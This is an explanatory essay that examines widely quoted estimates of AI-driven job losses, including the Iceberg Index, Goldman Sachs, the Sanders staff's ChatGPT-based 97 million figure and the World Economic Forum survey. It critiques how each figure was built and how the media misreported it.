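The researchers used a large language model to infer from each tool's description which skills the tool covered. They first showed the model examples from 600 occupations whose tasks people had already labelled. They held back another 300 occupations to check it and reviewed its answers by hand for consistency, but they don't report how often it was right.

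This is a weak test of whether a tool can do a job. The model worked from descriptions of the tools, presumably written by the people offering them, and nobody tested the tools on the work itself. A connector that saves email attachments to a folder could easily be counted as handling documents, even if a person still has to decide which documents matter. A tool that covers a skill in one setting is also counted as covering it in others, so Chopra and colleagues call the result an upper bound. Elsewhere they call it conservative because it considers only tools already on the market.

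The researchers behind the 11.7% figure ran two checks against outside data, but neither tested how they matched AI tools to skills. In the first, their descriptions of occupations identified 85% of common career moves as moves between similar jobs. That shows the descriptions are good at recognising similar jobs, but it isn't evidence about AI. In the second, they sorted states into three groups by exposure in technology jobs, and again by actual use of Anthropic's Claude. The two rankings put 69% of states in the same group, compared with about a third expected by chance. But this check covered only technology jobs, and most of the 11.7% comes from administrative, financial and professional work.

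### Why 11.7% isn't a share of workers

The 11.7% is a share of wages, which can differ from the share of hours. Suppose the 40 claims processors at the insurance company from earlier earn $50,000 a year each and the other 60 employees earn $80,000. AI could do half of the processors' work, worth $1 million a year, and a tenth of everyone else's, worth $480,000. The total is $1.48 million out of a wage bill of $6.8 million, or 22%, compared with 26% of hours.

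Chopra and colleagues put the exposed wages for the whole country at about $1.2 trillion. They give total US wages as $9.4 trillion, and 11.7% of that is $1.1 trillion, so the figures don't quite match.

The report behind the 11.7% figure compares it with a 2.2% "Surface Index", worth $211 billion. It describes the 2.2% as visible AI adoption, but the figure is an estimate of exposure in computing and technology jobs, chosen because people use AI most there. It isn't clear whether the figure counts all of those workers' pay or only the exposed part, because the report describes it both ways. The report says the $211 billion covers 1.9 million workers, which comes to about $111,000 each, close to a full technology salary.

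Chopra and colleagues state that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects". They say financial analysts will not disappear, even though AI may be able to do much of their routine work. MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg*, a public summary of the research, includes a similar caveat. A headline that AI can replace 11.7% of the workforce contradicts this caveat and presents a share of wages as a share of workers.

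Still, the researchers made the misreading easy. Their report introduces the 2.2% by claiming that AI restructuring led to more than 100,000 job losses in 2025, then calls the rest a "hidden mass" five times larger. Because the hidden part of an iceberg is made of the same material as the tip, a reader who thinks the tip is layoffs will naturally assume that five times as many are coming.

### What Goldman has measured since 2023

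In April 2026, Goldman economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced growth in US payrolls by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. She combined a score for how easily AI could replace workers in each occupation with an International Monetary Fund index of how much it could help them. By her estimate, AI's replacement of workers cut payroll growth by about 25,000 jobs a month, and its help to workers added about 9,000.

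These figures estimate the difference between actual employment and what it would have been without AI, but Fortune (2026) wrote that AI was "erasing" 16,000 jobs a month. Peng thought the true effect was probably smaller, because her method left out much of the hiring to build data centres.

By June 2026, the bank's estimate of job losses in the industries AI was affecting had fallen to about 11,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, attributes the improvement to data-centre construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. If so, losses elsewhere were nearer 20,000 a month. But in Zhao's account of the bank's October note, the shortfall in the most exposed industries was about 10,000 jobs, and construction hiring was a separate gain that roughly cancelled it out. On that reading, AI's net effect on the number of US jobs was close to zero.

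| Date | Goldman's figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 300 million full-time equivalents | Work worldwide that AI could technically do |
| March 2023 | 7% of US jobs | Jobs at least half exposed, which the economists assumed AI would replace |
| August 2025 | 6% to 7% of US workers | Forecast of displacement as companies adopt AI |
| April 2026 | 16,000 US jobs a month | Estimated drag on payroll growth |
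| June 2026 | 11,000 US jobs a month | Estimated drag in affected industries |
| June 2026 | 15 million US workers, over 9% | Forecast of displacement over ten years |
| December 2026 | 319,000 US construction jobs | Estimated growth above trend since 2022 linked to data centres |

The forecast of 15 million displaced workers averages 125,000 a month, more than ten times the June drag. The two aren't strictly comparable, because displaced workers can find new jobs and the drag allows for some of the jobs AI creates. But under the forecast, most of the disruption clearly comes later.

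The 319,000 construction figure is an estimate of how far hiring has run above its normal trend, and the work ends when the buildings are finished (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The new jobs are for electricians and builders, while Goldman sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. A designer who loses her job can't easily become an electrician, even if the national job total stays the same.

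Goldman's economists think a wave of layoffs is still coming. They expect 2027 to be another year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI begins to displace many more workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Briggs bases the prediction on the history of routine jobs, such as clerical and machine work. Their share of employment held steady while the economy grew, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover.

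That is decent evidence about earlier technologies, but it makes the forecast hard to test. You would expect a calm job market if companies were waiting for a recession to replace people with AI, but also if AI weren't replacing many people. Even a recession might not settle the question, since recessions destroy jobs with or without AI.

The bank's view of the current evidence has become more pessimistic. In August 2026 its economists said the effects were still limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By December, Dong was writing that they had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The bank also found that industries using more AI had weaker growth in jobs outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. Both links were statistically significant, but they don't prove that AI was the cause.

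### The case for measuring exposure

Chopra and colleagues compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the risk is without predicting when an earthquake will happen. A state that waits until layoffs appear in unemployment data will offer training a year after people needed it. In Tennessee, exposure is only 1.3% when counting technology jobs alone, but 11.6% on the full index, largely because of office and coordination work in factories and supply chains. A state government preparing only for factory robots could overlook the exposure of that work.

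The index can also show how risk is distributed across industries. Virginia and Iowa both score about 12%, but Virginia's exposure is mostly in finance and technology, while Iowa's is spread across many industries. Virginia could reasonably focus on retraining in those two sectors, but Iowa would need a broader approach.

But earthquake maps are based on records of past earthquakes, and there is no comparable record of AI job losses to check the index against. Chopra and colleagues also found that state GDP, income and unemployment each explained less than 5% of the variation in their index. They take this as a sign that the index picks up something standard statistics miss. They may be right, but those statistics would also explain little of the variation in an index of random numbers.

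Exposure may also be a poor predictor of job losses. In August 2025 Goldman's economists found no significant link between exposure and job growth, unemployment, layoffs or wages. The links they found later were with actual use of AI, which companies can report but exposure scores don't measure. Exposure scores may still help identify which jobs to watch. Peng's ranking, which separates replacement from assistance, puts telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors at the highest risk.

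The best argument for exposure measures is that they can help a state decide whom to retrain first, because they show which jobs are more exposed than others. Knowing that the national total is 11.7% rather than 8% or 20% helps very little with that decision.

The 300 million figure is Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate of how much of the world's work generative AI could technically do, expressed as full-time jobs. That work is spread across far more than 300 million people. The bank separately forecasts that AI will displace up to 9% of US workers, and it expects most of them to find other jobs. The 11.7% figure is a share of US wages rather than workers. It covers wages paid for skills that a language model matched to existing AI tools, and The Iceberg Index, the paper that reported it, says it doesn't predict job losses.

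## "AI could replace nearly 100 million US jobs"

The figure of 97 million comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (October 2025), a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who was the committee's senior minority member, had told the staff to examine what AI and automation could do to workers. Their calculation was similar to those of Goldman Sachs's economists and the Iceberg Index researchers, who estimated how much work AI could do and kept that separate from how many people would lose their jobs. The staff, however, presented their result as jobs replaced.

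The total equals about 58% of all US jobs in 2023. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% were at high risk, and the highest estimate from Goldman's economists was 35% of US work, in a scenario that combined robots with much more capable AI.

### From 15,638 tasks to 97 million jobs

The staff did not print the prompt they used, but they described the procedure.

1. They took the O*NET list of 867 occupations and found detailed tasks for 774 of them, 15,638 tasks in all. They left out some military and creative jobs.
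2. They asked GPT-4.1, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, to put each task in one of four categories: within ten years, technology could not do it, could do it with a person involved, could do part of it, or could do all of it. "Technology" covered language models, other machine-learning systems, automated machines and combinations of these.
3. They gave a job's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones and combined the ratings into one automation score per occupation.
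4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the occupation's 2023 headcount from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.
5. They added up the results.

This gave 89% for fast food and counter workers, or 3,310,372 jobs. It gave 64% for accountants, 47% for heavy truck drivers and 40% for registered nurses. The staff published results only for the 20 occupations with the largest estimated losses, which make up 32 million of the 97 million jobs. Readers cannot check the results for the other 750 or so occupations, which make up the remaining two-thirds.

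The total depends heavily on step 4, and the staff don't give the formula. Suppose a claims processor has three core tasks and one supplemental task. The model rates recording information as fully automatable, checking claims as partly automatable and negotiating with claimants as not automatable. It rates the supplemental task, training new staff, as automatable with a person involved. If the four categories count as 0, one-third, two-thirds and 1, the job scores 52%. If they count as 0, a quarter, a half and 1, it scores 46%. If only full automation counts, it scores 29%. With the same ratings, an insurer with 40 claims processors would lose 21, 19 or 11 of them, depending on the formula.

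Whichever formula the staff used, they treated the share of a job's tasks that machines could do as the share of its workers who would lose their jobs. The newsletter Faster, Please! called the exercise a gimmick and made the same objection. If machines could do 60% to 70% of a job's tasks, it said, the staff seemed to assume that 60% to 70% of the people doing that job would lose it. The newsletter's author found the method fuzzy and said he might have misread it, but the staff's own description supports his reading.

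The headcounts also seem to count home health and personal care aides twice. The staff predicted that 40% of home health aides (1,574,601 jobs) and 25% of personal care aides (973,098 jobs) would be replaced. Each prediction implies a workforce of about 3.9 million, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth* puts both kinds of aide in a single category, which had 3.96 million jobs in 2023. The staff appear to have applied both percentages to the same jobs and added the results, which replaces 64% of the category although neither rating was above 40%. Counting the aides once would lower the total by 1.0 to 1.6 million. That is small next to 97 million, but comparing the headcounts with the Bureau's table would have revealed the mistake.

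### Why it can't be a forecast

A forecast of job losses depends on cost, speed of adoption and customer demand, but the staff's procedure accounts for none of them. The 89% figure would be the same even if a kitchen robot cost far more than a cook, or if lower prices doubled the number of customers.

GPT-4.1 also had no special knowledge of the future. In their introduction, the staff quote ChatGPT's description of itself as working by "predicting the most likely next words" from patterns in text. GPT-4.1's prediction about whether software will drive trucks by 2035 therefore draws on what people had already written about self-driving trucks, presumably including articles about Frey and Osborne's study.

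Language models can also give different answers when a question is reworded. "Could technology do this task within ten years?" is likely to get a higher rating than "Will most employers have automated this task within ten years?" The staff don't say whether they tried other wordings or asked more than once. They report no comparison with human raters or past changes in employment, and they give no range for their estimate. Frey and Osborne at least tested whether their classifier could predict labels left out of its training data.

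Critics mostly objected to the use of a chatbot. ITIF's *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025) treats asking ChatGPT as absurd, and Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sarcastically commended the staff for their "pioneering use of ChatGPT". The larger problem is probably the step from rating tasks to estimating how many jobs would be replaced, which the staff would have faced even if a panel of robotics professors had rated all 15,638 tasks.

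ITIF's own reassurance doesn't work either, because it relies on a global figure instead of the staff's US prediction. The staff predicted that the United States would lose 97 million jobs in ten years, or nearly 6% a year. About 6% of US workers already lose their jobs each year to downsizing or closures, so the added losses would roughly double the rate. ITIF instead accepted the staff's misquotation of Goldman's 300 million as a prediction of jobs lost, and calculated that this would be only about 1% of the world's jobs a year.

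### Fast food workers in two tables

The staff used the Bureau's 2023 headcounts, so their results line up with its projections for 2023 to 2033.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2023 | Jobs replaced in ten years, Sanders's staff | Projected change, Bureau of Labor Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,734,100 | 3,310,372 (89%) | +212,500 (+5.7%) |
| Registered nurses | 3,300,100 | 1,309,563 (40%) | +197,200 (+6.0%) |
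| Heavy truck drivers | 2,211,300 | 1,031,940 (47%) | +102,000 (+4.6%) |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,562,000 | 992,214 (64%) | +91,400 (+5.8%) |

The staff counted jobs replaced, while the Bureau projects net job change, so in principle both could be right. But for both to be right about fast food, restaurants would have to create 3.5 million new counter jobs while machines replaced 3.3 million old ones.

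The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure can't settle the matter, because its projections could not show mass unemployment caused by AI, however likely it was. *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment in the final year. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, the projected number of jobs would not change. AI might well affect industries differently, but the Bureau has no data on how, and it considers any adjustment "highly speculative". It also warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

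The number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's report on the Bureau's occupational survey. Ten years at that pace would remove 39% of the jobs. The staff predicted 83%, which would take a fall of about 16% every year. The job is shrinking quickly, but much too slowly to match the staff's figure. However, one year is thin evidence, and AI may explain only part of the drop.

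### The staff's case

The staff openly labelled their main table "ChatGPT's prediction", and both times they printed it they added that "no one knows exactly what will happen". They said the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and described "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively.

They justified publishing it by arguing that companies were already telling investors they wanted fewer workers, and that executives were making the important choices while Congress did little. Lawmakers do need to think about bad outcomes before they happen, and the official projections don't include any, so it is reasonable for a Senate office to publish a scenario in which technology moves fast.

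But the staff's description of the scenario doesn't match how they built it. By their account, they asked the model what technology could do, not how corporations would behave. They mentioned aggressive corporations only when explaining the result.

The staff also collected evidence from companies, and some of it is better than the headline number. A JPMorgan Chase executive told investors to expect about 10% fewer operations staff over roughly five years, even as the business grew by more than 25%. That is a specific forecast from a bank that is enthusiastic about AI, and it is far below the 66% the staff predicted for office clerks. The staff also shortened a quotation in a misleading way. Their summary quotes UnitedHealth, a health insurer, as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls". The full sentence, in a table later in the report, continues "to the best resource". The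 executive was talking about AI routing calls, which the company already had to do somehow, not answering them.

### Which headlines kept ChatGPT

Sanders's office kept the phrase "ChatGPT-based model" in its press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, but left out the admission that nobody knows what will happen. It also wrote "up to 97 million", which sounds like the top of a range, though the staff never calculated one.

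Axios published the story first, as an exclusive headlined *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*. The article calls the analysis "ChatGPT-based" but includes none of the staff's caveats. Other outlets also left ChatGPT out of their headlines. In Fast Company's *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, Sullivan (2025) called the report "ChatGPT-assisted" in his first sentence. The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs* mentions ChatGPT in its opening paragraph, but its headline overstates the report's figure of 97 million. In Fortune's *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone*, Fore (2025) did not mention ChatGPT in the opening.

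Several outlets also called the document a "Senate report", which suggests a finding by the Senate, although one senator's committee staff wrote it. The Dallas Express used the phrase in its first line, though it kept "ChatGPT-based model" in the next paragraph. The television station FOX 29 used it in the headline *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* and told readers that ChatGPT had "partly informed" the analysis, although the model had rated every task. FOX 29 also mistook the list of 20 occupations for a study of 20 "major workforce sectors" and reported that 15 of them could lose more than half their jobs. The staff had picked those 20 out of 774 because their predicted losses were the largest.

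### A 32-hour week and a tax on robots

The report ends with a long list of proposals:

- a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay
- a tax on robots and AI, with the money going to displaced workers
- at least 20% of large companies' stock and 45% of their board seats for workers
- more than double the current union membership
- paid family and medical leave, and guaranteed pensions
- a $17 minimum wage
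- a ban on companies buying back their own shares

Most of these proposals don't depend on the 97 million forecast, and a reader could support all of them while rejecting it. The staff justify the shorter week mainly by citing a rise of more than 400% in worker productivity since the 1940s. On pensions, Sanders had already released a report about the country's retirement crisis in 2024. Even a reader who accepts the forecast could think share buybacks have nothing to do with it.

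The robot tax does depend on displacement, since its purpose is to compensate workers who lose their jobs to machines. The staff describe it as an excise tax on the technology but propose no rate, so they never use the 97 million figure to calculate how much the tax should raise. One of their less noticed proposals would help more with the underlying question, because it would begin to supply the evidence they lacked. It would require employers who file WARN notices to report when automation caused the layoffs, and it would extend the law to smaller layoffs.

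### What Sanders says now

Sanders went on using the number in an article and a Senate speech without mentioning that it came from ChatGPT. *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, which he wrote for the Guardian about a month after the report, said the report had "found" that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs, and listed five of the percentages. On 25 February 2026, he told the Senate about his "well-researched report" in a speech announcing a bill to stop the building of new AI data centres, according to the official transcript, the Congressional Record (2026).

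In the Congressional Record for 22 June, Sanders instead credits "leading experts in the AI industry" with the view that tens of millions of jobs could disappear over the next decade. This vaguer claim is easier to defend because industry executives have made such predictions, though those predictions are also opinions.

On 2 December 2026, Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. The declaration has no legal force because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, quotes him warning of the "possible loss of many millions of jobs". Curi (2026), who saw the prepared remarks, reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that his emphasis had moved to the risk of human extinction. Neither article reports him using the 100 million figure. Gioino includes it as background,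 attributing it to a 2025 warning from his office, and doesn't mention ChatGPT.

Sanders's staff produced the 97 million figure by asking a language model which job tasks technology could do within ten years. They then assumed that the share of automatable work in each occupation would equal the share of workers replaced. The ratings are one model's untested predictions of what will be technically possible. The total also probably counts some care workers twice.

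## "92 million jobs displaced by 2030"

For *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), the World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, asked employers how many people they expected to need. It extrapolated from their answers that 92 million jobs would disappear worldwide between 2025 and 2030, and it expected 170 million new jobs to appear, a net gain of 78 million. People often quote one of these numbers as an effect of AI, but the Forum attributes only 9 million of the 92 million to AI.

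### From 1,043 employers to 1.18 billion workers

The World Economic Forum ran its survey between May and September 2024, with help from business schools, trade associations and research institutes around the world. It sought responses from chief executives and heads of personnel, training or strategy at leading companies with at least 500 employees, and received 1,043 from companies that together employ 14.1 million people. It deliberately left out small businesses and informal work.

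Each employer listed job roles it expected to grow, shrink or stay the same, along with roles that were small but growing, naming up to five in each group. It then estimated what share of its staff worked in each group and how much the changing groups would grow or shrink by 2030. For each role, the Forum combined the employers' answers into a percentage change, then multiplied that by the number of employees in the matching occupation worldwide, using data from the International Labour Organization (ILO).

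Suppose 100 surveyed employers give forecasts for claims processors. Fifty expect to cut them by 20%, 30 expect no change and 20 expect to add 10%. Ignoring some further weighting, the average loss is 10% and the average gain is 2%. If the world has 10 million claims processors, the estimate would be 1 million jobs displaced and 200,000 created, although nearly all of those 10 million people work for companies that didn't answer the survey.

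The estimate for farmworkers relies most on this step. The Forum counts more than 200 million of them and expects 35 million more by 2030, which is 45% of the net gain in jobs. But the surveyed companies employ only 14.1 million people across all industries. A large food company may know its own plans well and still have little idea how many people other farms will hire.

The Forum describes the 92 million as 8% of total employment, but it is 8% of the 1.18 billion employees in roles for which the survey received enough answers. The Forum counts 2.76 billion employees worldwide, so 92 million is about 3% of them. It made no estimate for the other 1.58 billion and warns readers not to treat its results as comprehensive. A complete total could be much higher.

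Large companies' plans probably lean towards growth too. A retailer that expects to open 100 shops may be planning to take customers from smaller rivals, whose staff would lose their jobs. The survey would count the retailer's new jobs but miss the losses, because it didn't include the smaller rivals.

### How much of it is AI

The Forum also asked employers which trends were behind the changes they expected, and divided the jobs among those trends. The table shows figures for five of the trends, in millions of jobs, taken from the Forum's chapter on the jobs outlook.

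| Cause | Created | Displaced | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to digital technology | 19 | 9 | +10 |
| AI and information processing | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| Ageing and shrinking working-age populations | 11 | 7 | +4 |
| Rising cost of living | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Slower economic growth | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Employers expected robots and autonomous systems to remove 5 million more jobs than they create. They expected net gains of 9 million jobs from growing working-age populations, 5 million from adapting to climate change, 3 million from cutting emissions, 1 million from new energy technology, and 5 million from trade restrictions, industrial subsidies and geopolitical conflict combined.

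AI therefore accounts for about a tenth of the 92 million. The Forum calls a job "displaced" if any of these trends removes it, so the total includes jobs lost to ageing populations or slowing economies.

The estimate of 9 million jobs displaced by AI is itself uncertain. Employers named digital access, AI and robots as the main reasons for the decline of clerical jobs such as cashiers. A supermarket that replaces cashiers with self-checkouts and a phone app could reasonably attribute the losses to any of the three, and the Forum doesn't explain in its methodology how it divided such losses. Counting all 9 million jobs displaced by digital access as AI losses too would bring AI's share to 18 million, still only about a fifth of the total.

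The employers also answered in mid-2024, and their views of AI had been changing quickly. The Forum's 2023 edition listed graphic design as a moderately growing occupation, but the 2025 edition ranked it just outside the ten fastest-declining ones. Because that five-year forecast reversed after two years, such forecasts are not a firm basis for career advice.

### The reassuring version

The World Economic Forum's press release put "78 Million New Job Opportunities" in its headline. CNN highlighted a finding that 40% of employers expected to reduce staff where AI can automate tasks. A news story reposted as Kowatek's *AI could create 78 million more jobs than it eliminates by 2030* said CNN had missed the wider picture, but then attributed all 170 million new jobs and all 92 million lost jobs to AI.

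By the Forum's estimates, attributing all 92 million job losses to AI exaggerates its effect about tenfold. AI's net contribution is 2 million jobs, so attributing the whole net gain to AI exaggerates its effect nearly fortyfold. The 40% that CNN chose is the share of employers planning cuts of any size, so it doesn't measure how many jobs would be lost. Two-thirds of the employers surveyed also planned to hire people with AI skills.

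Even if the forecast net gain is correct, it would not help many of the people who lose their jobs. The Forum expects the most new jobs in farm work, delivery driving, construction, shop sales and food processing, and the largest losses among clerks and secretaries. A new farm job in Ethiopia would not help a secretary who loses a job in Manchester. The Forum also estimated that 11 of every 100 workers worldwide would need training by 2030 and be unlikely to get it.

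### Was the 2020 forecast right?

In the report's 2020 edition, the Forum forecast that a shift of work from people to machines could displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and create 97 million. That date has passed, but nobody can say whether the forecast was right.

Neither US statistics nor any worldwide count records whether a machine took a job. At most, the forecast's net gain of 12 million jobs might show up in employment totals, but that is about 0.4% of the world's employees. The Forum's worldwide total includes about 580 million people it added by assuming that China has the same mix of jobs as everywhere else, because the ILO data has no occupational breakdown for China. A 3% error in that adjustment would be larger than the gain.

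The pandemic makes it even harder to check the forecast of 97 million jobs created and 85 million lost. The World Economic Forum notes in its introduction to the 2025 edition that global unemployment fell from 6.6% in 2020 to 4.9%, the lowest rate since 1991. That is consistent with the forecast, but it would be equally consistent with 20 million jobs created and 8 million lost, which is the same net gain.

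The 2020 figure of 85 million covered jobs lost to machines, while the newer figure of 92 million covers jobs lost to every trend the Forum asked about, so the increase doesn't show growing fear of AI.

### Asking the same employers again

Employers' forecasts are easier to check when researchers survey the same companies repeatedly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses standing panels of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, most of them run by central banks. Executives in the American panel regularly forecast their own sales and employment for the next 12 months, and researchers have found that these forecasts closely match the actual results. This is good evidence that executives know their own businesses, but their forecasts about AI cover three years, and none of those periods has ended yet.

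Nearly 6,000 executives answered the AI questions between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not changed their company's headcount over the previous three years. The average reported effect on headcount was a fall of 0.09% in the United States and 0.14% in Britain, and a rise of 0.07% in Germany and 0.32% in Australia.

These averages are less precise than they look. Executives picked one of five categories, and the researchers counted every cut of more than 5% as 7.5%, even if a company had replaced 40% of its staff. If one company in 100 had done that, the true average would be about 0.3 percentage points lower, more than three times the reported American effect. Like layoff announcements, the survey misses firms that AI helps to close or create.

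The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI reducing employment by 0.7% on average, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a cut of 1.2%. British executives expected 1.4%, up from 0.8% in the British panel's early 2025 responses, and executives there expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

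This view is gloomier than that of the employers in the Forum's survey, who expected AI to create slightly more jobs than it displaced. The executives in the four-country survey answered more than a year later, and all work in rich countries. They may not know much more about AI, since they used it for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

Employees were more hopeful. Asked the same questions, American workers expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5%.

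### How half a million became "9x"

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 senior financial executives at US companies how much AI had changed their companies' headcount in 2025 and would change it in 2026. Weighted to match the mix of companies in the economy, the answers showed essentially no effect in 2025 and an expected fall of 0.4%, or about 502,000 jobs, in 2026.

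The uncertainty range runs from 78,000 to 925,000 jobs. Large companies expected that they would shrink because of AI, while small ones expected to grow slightly. Baslandze and colleagues concluded that the effect would be hard to detect in national statistics.

Fortune published the result under the headline *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026). The "9x" comes from dividing 502,000 by 55,000, the number of announced cuts that employers had attributed to AI in 2025. But the 502,000 is a net change in headcount, which subtracts jobs that AI adds, while the 55,000 counts only announced cuts. The finance chiefs' own figure for 2025 was about zero, so the ninefold increase can't be derived from the survey alone. Across the uncertainty range of the 502,000 estimate, the same division would give anything from 1.4 to 17 times.

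Angelo also reported that 44% of finance chiefs planned AI-related job cuts. In the survey, 44% described some roles or responsibilities that AI would replace, which does not necessarily mean job cuts, because a company can move the people affected to other work.

To his credit, Angelo called the half million a "rounding error" compared with the whole workforce, and in his headline he described the number as a fraction of the doomsday predictions. But a reader who remembers only "9x" won't know how large either number is.

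### Layoffs expected and layoffs made

The New York Fed has asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August since 2024. In 2025, 1% of service companies using AI said they had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, and 13% expected to do so in the coming months (Ma, 2025, *You’re much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI*). In 2026, the share reporting such layoffs was 4% (Liberty Street Economics, 2026, *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*).

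This suggests that companies expect more AI layoffs than they make, but the comparison is imperfect. The 2026 question covered February to August, after the months the 13% were probably thinking of. The group had also changed, because the share of service companies using AI had risen from 40% to 61%. Reported layoffs did quadruple, though from a very low base.

Slower hiring was more common than layoffs. About 15% of service companies using AI said they had hired fewer people than they would have without it, and 13% said they had hired more. The net effect on hiring is unclear because the survey didn't ask how many more or fewer people each company had hired. No manufacturer using AI reported layoffs because of it.

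### A quarter of US workplaces use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million companies, far more than any panel of executives. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau added a longer set of questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses replied, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services. The share that did rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The broader question that replaced the old one also counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements. Under the new question, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*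 (2026).

In the latest figures, which Lichtenberg reported in December 2026, 25.0% of establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. Much of the nearly sevenfold increase from 3.7% three years earlier comes from the new question.

Other surveys give very different estimates of AI use for the same country at the same time. At the end of 2025, the Census survey estimated that 18% of businesses used AI and that those businesses had 32% of all employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 78% of American executives said their companies used AI. The executives chose from a list that included robotics and image processing, which probably reminded them of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

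Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. Early in 2025, about 9% expected to use it within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was about the same, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). More recently, use has been 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. But the New York figures suggest that firms have overestimated how soon AI would lead to layoffs.

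Few businesses in the Census survey said that AI had reduced their headcount. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share at 2% but doesn't specify whether that means 2% of all firms or of those using AI. If it is 2% of all firms, about one AI-using firm in nine has cut jobs because of AI. If it is 2% of AI users, fewer than one firm in 250 overall has done so.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to report cutting jobs if they had built AI into more of their business functions or invested more in it. Once the researchers accounted for that, the number of tasks workers used AI for made no significant difference. A company whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails is probably a poor guide to what happens when a company redesigns its claims department around AI. Most firms so far use AI in the first way, so the 2% may rise as more of them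 move to the second. The link between deeper AI use and job cuts is a correlation, though, and companies that were already cutting costs may have invested in AI as part of the same plan.

### The companies that grew by 10%

The payments company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs used company records to follow nearly 22,000 firms. Those that spent the most on AI grew their headcount by 10.2% in the two years after they started spending on it, with much of the growth in entry-level jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the study and casts doubt on whether AI caused the growth, because these firms spent an average of only $33 per employee a month.

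That would be a remarkable return on roughly $400 a year. A more ordinary explanation is that companies expecting to grow buy more software of every kind. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing firms with others that adopted AI later, but whatever led a company to adopt early may also have led it to hire. Firms that spent about $3 per employee a month saw no significant change. That is consistent with more AI leading to more jobs, but also with companies that have money to spend both buying AI and hiring.

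### "56% of managers expect layoffs"

In November 2026, ResumeTemplates.com published a poll in which 56% of US managers expected their employers to cut staff in the first half of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026), 21% called the cuts definite and 35% probable. Managers could choose several reasons for the planned cuts, and 43% named weak sales while 41% named AI or automation. If those shares refer to the managers who expected cuts, about 23% of all the managers linked an expected cut to AI or automation.

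The poll counted a cut of any size. At the usual US rate of job loss from downsizing and closures, about 6% a year, a company of 200 people would lose an average of six jobs in six months. Many would cut none and a few would cut dozens, but it isn't surprising that managers at companies with more than 100 employees often expect to cut at least one job.

The larger problem is that some respondents may not have been qualified to answer. ResumeTemplates.com used Pollfish, an online service that finds respondents through mobile apps, often by offering a small reward for finishing a survey. To take this poll, people had to say they were full-time managers who knew their employer's staffing plans. The survey ended for anyone who said no, so people who wanted the reward had a reason to say yes.

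Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found impostors could make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specific groups. That figure is a worst case, not an estimate for Pollfish. To avoid the problem in their own American and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their job and company, and don't pay them.

Impostors who answered at random would push the result towards 50%. An earlier poll by the same website offered four answers, two meaning yes and two meaning no, so someone choosing at random would predict layoffs half the time. If 20% of real managers expected cuts but 60% of the respondents were impostors clicking at random, the poll would report 38%. Nobody outside the polling company can tell how much this affected the 56%, and a sample of 1,000 doesn't help, because surveying more people in the same way doesn't reduce the share of impostors.

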